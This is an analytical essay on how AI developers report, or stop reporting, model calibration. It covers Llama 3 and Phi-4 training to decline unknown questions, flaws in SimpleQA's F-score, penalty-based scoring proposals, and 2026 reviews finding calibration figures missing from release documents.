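The procedure produces refusals only for questions that Llama 3 "consistently" gets wrong, so the model may go on guessing at questions it sometimes gets right. For example, a question it answers correctly in three out of ten attempts produces no refusal. The number of attempts also affects how cautious the model becomes. With only five, a question that the model gets right 20% of the time has a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) of being answered wrong every time and treated as unknown.

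Meta says it wants the model to answer only questions it has knowledge about and to refuse those it is unsure of. Its description of the method includes no test of whether this worked. This is a grade 5 disclosure because it contains only a remark about overconfidence and a method for reducing it.

Elsewhere in the document, Meta tested how much the pre-trained models' MMLU scores changed with the prompt, the order of the options and the symbols used to label them. It found the models very robust, especially the largest. These tests measured accuracy, which can stay the same even when the probabilities the models assign to their chosen answers change.

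### Why Phi-4's score fell when it declined more questions

Microsoft trained Phi-4, a small open-weight model, with a similar method and explains in more detail how the training affected a benchmark score. Microsoft writes that without this training, Phi-4 would almost never indicate that it lacked an answer. If asked for the 297th highest ranked tennis player, for example, it would generate a made-up but plausible answer.

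The training began with trivia questions from sources such as TriviaQA. Microsoft ran Phi-4 several times on each question to estimate its chance of answering correctly. GPT-4o then supplied a correct answer, a refusal and an unanswerable version of the question. For example, "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" might be changed to ask about a made-up person named Edgar Greenwood.

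In supervised fine-tuning, Phi-4 learned to give the correct answer to questions it usually got right, and to refuse those it usually got wrong and all the unanswerable versions. It would therefore learn to decline a question it got right three times in ten, while Llama 3's method would produce no refusal. A difference in how often two such models decline may come from these cut-offs, and needn't mean that one is better at recognizing which questions it can answer.

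The next stage used DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected replies. Correct answers were preferred to refusals if Phi-4 sometimes got the question right, and refusals were preferred to wrong answers if it sometimes got the question wrong. Many questions would meet both conditions, and for those the training ranked a correct answer first, a refusal second and a wrong answer last, but set no minimum probability of success for attempting an answer.

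As post-training went on, Phi-4 attempted fewer SimpleQA questions. Microsoft considers this an improvement, although the final model has a lower F-score than the base model. (The F-score is SimpleQA's combined measure, which gives some credit for declining.) Microsoft uses this invented example to show how that can happen. The last column is the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

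| | Right | Wrong | Declined | F-score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training to decline | 6% | 94% | 0% | 6.0% | −0.88 |
| After training to decline | 3% | 3% | 94% | 5.7% | 0.00 |

(Microsoft gives the second F-score as 5.6%, but the exact value is 5.66%.) The model loses three right answers and avoids 91 wrong ones, which most users would welcome, but its F-score still falls. The reason is easier to see with the formula written per hundred questions, where $c$ is the number of right answers and $a$ is the number attempted:

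$$F = \frac{2c}{100 + a}.$$

If a model goes from attempting every question to attempting almost none, the F-score's denominator falls from 200 to just over 100. It halves only if the model stops answering altogether. A model that first answers everything and then loses half its right answers will therefore always get a lower F-score, however many errors it avoids.

That seems reasonable for a model that starts with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, because losing 30 right answers is serious when there are only 40 errors to avoid. At 6% accuracy, the same rule gives more weight to three lost right answers than to 91 avoided errors. Microsoft objects to the F-score specifically in this low range of accuracy, and the objection is convincing there.

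Readers can also tell little from the F-score alone about how often a model answers incorrectly instead of declining. Phi-4's final score was 3.0, which a model could get by answering 3% of the questions correctly and 97% incorrectly, or by answering about 1.5% correctly and declining nearly all the rest. The first model would be useless as a source of obscure facts, while the second would be harmless because it would rarely give a wrong answer.

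Still, one reason to penalise refusals is that training can make a model so cautious that it withholds factual information. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucinations, uses a similar F-score to address this. It also reports the percentages of correct, false and declined answers, which largely solves Microsoft's problem.

SimpleQA is also a lenient test for a model that has learned to refuse. Microsoft says small models can answer only 5–10% of SimpleQA's questions, so declining nearly all of them is sensible, but a model could do that without recognizing the few it can answer. A test on which the model knows about half the answers would show more clearly whether it declines the right questions. Microsoft also reports that even after this training, Phi-4 sometimes answers "Who is X?" with an invented biography when X is merely a plausible name.

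For mathematics contests, Microsoft gave models an explicit reason to decline. The prompt stated that a right answer earned 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing. Guessing pays when

$$6q > 1.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > 0.25,$$

where $q$ is the chance of being right. With five options, a random guess succeeds 20% of the time, so a model with no idea should leave the question blank. This is close to the later proposal in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to state the required confidence in the question. Total scores don't reveal how models used the option, though. On a 25-question contest, 15 right answers and 10 wrong ones earn 90 points, and so do 14 right answers, 4 blanks and 7 wrong ones.

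### What open weights let others measure

Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that it could not recompute some benchmark results for models comparable to its largest, Llama 3 405B, because their developers had not released the pre-trained model or did not provide token probabilities.

Outsiders can measure an open-weight model's calibration when its developer doesn't report it. Researchers did this for Meta's Llama-2-70B in 2023, and others later found the official Llama-3.1-8B reasonably well calibrated. A missing calibration figure in a release document is therefore not evidence that the model is poorly calibrated. Like the Llama results, the SimpleQA calibration errors given earlier for two closed models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, are grade 3.

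Token probabilities can also reveal problems unrelated to factual questions. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yiming Zhang and colleagues asked Llama-2-13B-chat for a random number between 1 and 10. Each number should have a probability of 10%, but the model assigned more than 60% to "5". Repeated sampling would also reveal a bias that large in a closed model.

To find out which stage of post-training harms calibration, researchers need the weights from after each stage, not just the released ones, or they have to repeat the training themselves. The developer already has these intermediate versions. Microsoft, for instance, lists Phi-4's benchmark scores by stage, including MMLU accuracy of 82.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 84.8% after the first round of DPO and 84.8% at the end. Reporting calibration error alongside those scores would have provided the stage-by-stage comparison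 that OpenAI left out for GPT-4.

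## Did calibration reporting lapse, and why?

Two reviews from 2026 looked for calibration measurements in the release documents that followed GPT-4's and found none. OpenAI had reported calibration once and then stopped, but the other developers don't appear to have made a practice of reporting it. Neither review quotes a developer's reason for leaving calibration out, so readers can only judge the possible explanations by how well they fit the dates and what developers published elsewhere.

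### What the two reviews checked

In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the documents for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and open-weight models such as Gemma 3 and OLMo 3. None of the documents reports calibration, though they cover dozens of benchmarks. In a footnote, the researchers describe the review as an illustration, not a complete survey, and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

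In November 2026, Hu and colleagues made the broader claim that since GPT-4 "no subsequent major model releases have explicitly evaluated calibration". Their appendix lists 29 documents from ten developers, starting with GPT-4V (GPT-4 with image input). The test used there is whether a document includes metrics that compare the model's confidence with its correctness, which is narrower than the claim in the main text.

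The two reviews cover 34 distinct documents, four of which appear in both. Thirty of the 34 date from before 2026. The reviews fill some gaps left by the earlier sections by ruling out grade 1 for GPT-4o, o1, GPT-5 and gpt-oss, and for Claude 3, 3.5, 3.7, 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Neither review includes Claude 2, PaLM 2, Gemini 2.0 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

Both are position papers that urge more attention to calibration, so a gap helps their case, and neither describes its search method. A single calibration error figure in a benchmark table would be easy to miss, and several cards include Humanity's Last Exam, whose standard scoring produces one. Hu and colleagues also leave out GPT-4.5, Gemini 1.0 and everything after GPT-5.5. This probably doesn't change the result, because the hallucination and honesty results described earlier for GPT-4.5, Gemini 1.0, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 contain no calibration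 metric either.

The phrase "explicitly evaluated" is harder to defend. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 is on the list, but it calls calibration a key theme and treats net scores as evidence of it. Hu and colleagues are right that the card has no calibration metric, but Anthropic did try to evaluate calibration, using a measure that can't show it.

The answer also depends on which disclosures count:

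| What counts as reporting | Developers' disclosures from after GPT-4 to the end of 2025 | Did reporting stop? |
|---|---|---|
| A plot or error figure in a release document (grade 1) | None in the 30 documents | Yes, after one report |
| The same, published anywhere by the developer (grades 1 and 2) | OpenAI's SimpleQA plots, October 2024 | Not until after October 2024 |
| Also counts of declined answers (grade 4) | Gemini 1.0, Phi-4, several OpenAI cards, Claude Opus 4.5 | No, more developers took it up |

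The last row gives the most favourable answer only by including results that don't measure calibration.

### A practice or a single report?

Hu and colleagues write that the practice of reporting calibration "has disappeared" and should be restored. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call the GPT-4 report a notable exception, a description that fits the evidence better. Neither review examined release documents from before GPT-4, where any evidence of an earlier practice would be. The other early measurements described above came from an Anthropic research paper and an outside evaluation at Stanford.

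Only OpenAI's calibration reporting can fairly be said to have lapsed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), a yearly scoring of how much AI companies disclose, counts a company as having regressed if it no longer discloses something it once did. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. By the same standard, OpenAI regressed when it released GPT-4o without a calibration plot. Google, Meta and xAI have no known earlier calibration disclosure to regress from.

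### Did a bad result put developers off?

The GPT-4 plots showed that post-training made the model worse on one measure, and a competitor that published no such plot had no such result to explain. That may have discouraged OpenAI from publishing another, but this is an inference. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) offers some indirect support, as it found companies more willing to share information about capabilities than about limitations, risks and mitigations. The gap for limitations was tiny, though, with companies earning 60% of the available points, against 62% for capabilities.

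OpenAI's later conduct counts against the idea that it wanted to hide the result. It published SimpleQA plots in which all four of its models overstated their confidence, and it reported that o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 on PersonQA. In September 2025, its researchers reprinted the GPT-4 plots in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Embarrassment may still have influenced what went into system cards, which probably get more press attention than research papers.

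### Reasoning models and the choice of signal

The shift to reasoning models can't explain why developers stopped publishing calibration plots, because Claude 3 and Llama 3 came out without any before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Token probabilities are much less informative when a model reasons before it answers, which is a good reason not to repeat the same plot today. But OpenAI still measured o1-preview's calibration a month after its release, using stated confidence and answer frequency.

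Disagreement over which confidence signal to use is a more plausible obstacle, since a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on another. Even for multiple-choice questions, a researcher has to decide which tokens represent the answer, and there is no standard prompt for asking a model to state its confidence. A developer that published a figure for one signal could expect complaints that it had picked the wrong one.

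Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the lack of calibration reporting to "convention, not difficulty". They note that most benchmarks in current reports already provide everything a calibration metric needs. They offer no testimony from developers to support the claim about convention. Their claim that difficulty isn't the reason is better supported, since anyone who runs Humanity's Last Exam with its standard prompt already collects the confidence scores.

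Long free-form answers are harder to score. Hu and colleagues suggest grouping replies that mean the same thing and splitting long answers into separate factual claims, though they note that both steps can introduce errors. This difficulty might justify omitting a calibration figure for written reports or biographies, but not for MMLU or SimpleQA.

Developers might also expect calibration to improve by itself as models become more capable. Hu and colleagues reject this, citing research on models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters in which larger models were no better calibrated. That research examined how errors build up while a model generates text, so it is only indirect evidence about confidence in factual answers.

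### How accuracy scores reward guessing

The most developed explanation concerns the benchmarks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by three OpenAI researchers and one from Georgia Tech, argues that false answers begin in pre-training and that they persist through post-training because benchmarks reward guessing.

The argument about pre-training begins with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out a new one. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, the researchers expect a base model to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts, even if the training data contains no mistakes. Their general result is

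$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here err is the share of the base model's statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the error rate on an easier task that uses the model's probabilities only to sort statements into valid and invalid ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small for birthdays because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones.

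The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements it assigns a probability above $1/|E|$ and the total probability of those same statements in the training text. Pre-training pushes this difference towards zero. A base model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones therefore has to produce errors, unless it is badly calibrated in this sense. The researchers reprint the GPT-4 plots as evidence that base models are often calibrated.

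The *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, April 2026) concludes that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". This conclusion concerns $\delta$, which rises when a model learns to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, because the model then departs from the patterns in its training text. The confidence it states in its remaining answers can still match its accuracy, so the conclusion is not a reason to stop reporting calibration.

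Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $q$ of being right earns $q$ points on average, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Developers choose training data and methods partly by these scores, so they tend to select models that guess.

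The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer and no points for declining. The expected score for answering is then

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q(1-t)-(1-q)t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}.$$

The denominator is positive, so answering pays exactly when $q > t$. This is the SimpleQA paper's penalty rule, solved for the penalty instead of the threshold. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% give penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3, as in the *Nature* version. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 67%.)

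Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" adds the proposals to state the penalty in the question and to apply it to well-known benchmarks instead of creating more hallucination tests.

Running the same questions at several thresholds would also test what the researchers call behavioural calibration. Suppose a model answers 200 questions at a threshold of 50% but declines them at 75%. If its choices are well calibrated, its chance of being right on each question should lie between those figures. If it gets only 80 of them right, or 40%, it is overconfident in that range. Evaluators could draw a rough calibration plot from a few runs without asking the model for a percentage, although its choices may vary from run to run.

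### Ten benchmarks and a test of stated penalties

The researchers examined ten benchmarks to see how common this kind of scoring is. They took eight from two popular leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

The exception is WildBench, which uses real user requests and a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations scores 5 or 6, and one that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4. A reply that admits ignorance could therefore score lower than one containing false statements.

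The sample is small, and the researchers chose the tests for their influence, not at random. They also note exceptions elsewhere in HELM, such as BBQ, where "unknown" is often the right answer. Still, developers care about these tests, since Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes several of them or close variants.

For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether different scoring would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces false answers. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined. The table shows average scores before and after adding this check. A score of 1 means every answer was right:

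| Model | Plain accuracy | One-point penalty, not stated | One-point penalty, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to reject it. With a one-point penalty, the check raised every model's score whether or not the question stated the penalty, so much of the benefit comes from the penalty itself. Stating the penalty also raised every model's score before the check, most of all Grok 4's, because models can adjust how often they answer.

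Kalai and colleagues report that the check also improved accuracy when the question included an instruction to make a best guess. But that condition used a different method, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined, so the result doesn't show that declining can raise accuracy.

A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models shows the effect of the instructions more directly:

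| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Under ordinary conditions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models must answer every question, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy under ordinary conditions came from declining to answer more often rather than from a lack of knowledge.

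The same figures show that GPT-5-mini was good at choosing which questions to decline. When it was free to decline, 43% of its answers were right. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred but got only about six more right, a success rate of roughly 9% on the added answers. Testing the imaginary Models A and C in the same way could have distinguished them, since they had the same counts but declined different questions.

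Without the consistency check, all four models in the main experiment scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, although the questions stated the rule, so they would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues take this as evidence of strong overconfidence. The paper comes close to a grade 2 disclosure for GPT-5, since most of the team worked at OpenAI, but it includes neither a calibration plot nor a calibration error.

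### Does this explain the missing calibration figures?

The argument about scoring explains models' guessing better than it explains why reports omit calibration. Declining to answer lowers a model's accuracy score, but publishing its calibration error doesn't. A developer can have its model answer every question and give its confidence as a percentage each time, then report both accuracy and calibration. Accuracy rankings still give developers little reason to do this work.

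Two outside evaluations, Humanity's Last Exam and Stanford's HELM, include calibration, but neither has made calibration figures common in release documents, which shows how weak the incentive to report them is.

Other researchers have mostly accepted the claim that scoring rewards guessing. Hu and colleagues list such scoring among the root causes of overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider penalties for wrong answers compatible with their own proposal to report calibration separately.

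Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, also supports the argument but thinks the remedy is incomplete. He rescored the published SimpleQA results with a penalty of 2 points. Claude 3 Sonnet, which had declined 75% of the questions, came first, and o1-preview, which had ranked first with a penalty of 1, fell to fifth. He recommends publishing scores for a range of penalties so that readers can choose one based on how much errors matter to them.

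Ravikumar also addresses the objection that several developers have already made their models better at declining without any change to the main benchmarks. If post-training is enough, scoring can't be the decisive obstacle. He replies with a study in which training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining unanswerable questions. That average comes from only two pairs of models, so it shows that progress can reverse but not that new scoring is necessary.

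Some leaderboards already penalise wrong answers, including AA-Omniscience, which Ravikumar mentions. In that benchmark's original paper, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Anthropic later used the benchmark, which suggests that developers will adopt a score with penalties when one is available, but also that such a score can replace a calibration figure rather than lead to one.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question, and that the paper's scoring ignores hedges such as "I would guess".

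### What indices and laws ask for

A developer can earn credit for thorough evaluation without measuring calibration. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the transparency index's report on GPT-4, awards the point for evaluating capabilities because OpenAI published scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag. The criteria give accuracy as an example of a suitable measure.

OpenAI did not get the index's point for demonstrating limitations, despite GPT-4's calibration plots. That point requires examples the general public can understand, and the assessors found that the system card described limitations without clearly demonstrating them. The plots may have helped OpenAI's score elsewhere, since the index also covers trustworthiness, which could easily include calibration.

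The 2025 edition found that companies usually publish many evaluations but often too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, and OpenAI's score fell by 14 points. The drop is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and added new companies. They suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Those incentives could also explain why a developer would publish dozens of accuracy scores but leave out calibration.

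Legal requirements can't have applied for most of the period. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) both date from 2025, so neither could have required a calibration plot for GPT-4o, Claude 3 or Llama 3.

Their effect on later documents is less clear. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU code scored slightly higher, mainly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. The two 2026 reviews found no calibration metric in the cards for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, both of which came out after the two texts. This suggests that the new rules had not made public calibration figures routine, but it doesn't show what the texts require, because a company could give information to a regulator privately.

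### Proposals for a calibration column

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to include a calibration score and every major leaderboard to have a column for it. They want peer reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in method, like failing to report basic training settings. Hu and colleagues make a similar proposal, with expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score as the metrics. They also want technical reports to include calibration plots again, so that readers can see how much calibration a model loses in post-training. Outsiders can't measure that loss for closed models.

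Hu and colleagues propose reporting how well an agent's confidence predicts whether it will complete a task. They leave open how to measure calibration at each step, where an early mistake can affect every step that follows.

One objection is that people often prefer direct, confident answers, so perfect calibration may not make a better product. Hu and colleagues reply that measuring confidence and showing it to users are separate decisions. A developer could hide confidence scores from users and still use them to decide when a model should search the web or pass a question to a person.

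Cost is a weak reason not to report calibration, at least for short factual questions. The four-model experiment in *Nature* cost about $2,800 in total, even though it covered 4,326 questions under several scoring rules and involved repeated answers. Asking a model for its confidence as a percentage in a test that a developer is already running would add very little to the cost.

A calibration column would still need reporting rules. Ravikumar wants leaderboards to specify the bins they use for ECE or show that the result holds under several binning choices. Developers would also have to use the same confidence signal and prompt for their figures to be comparable.

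Ravikumar's main objection concerns models that decline questions at different rates. In OpenAI's SimpleQA table, the share of questions declined ranges from 0.9% to 75.3%. A calibration score based only on answered questions would cover almost the whole test for one model and a self-selected quarter of it for another.

Suppose two models each state 90% confidence on 50 questions and 50% on another 50:

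| Model | Right at 90% | Right at 50% | ECE if it answers all 100 | ECE if it declines the 50% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 80% | 20% | 20 points | 10 points |
| G | 70% | 50% | 10 points | 20 points |

Model F halves its calibration error by declining the questions on which it was most overconfident. This fits Ravikumar's warning that a model answering only when confident will look better calibrated for that reason alone. Model G's error rises because it declines the questions on which its confidence was accurate. Declining can therefore raise or lower the error, and a reader who sees only the final column can't tell which has happened.

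Ravikumar proposes printing the abstention rate beside the calibration score and treating scores as strictly comparable only when models answer the same share of questions. Another solution is to make every model give a best guess, as the confidence prompt for SimpleQA does. This scores all models on the same questions, but under an instruction that most users never give. A developer using this method would still need to publish how often the model declines when it isn't told to guess.
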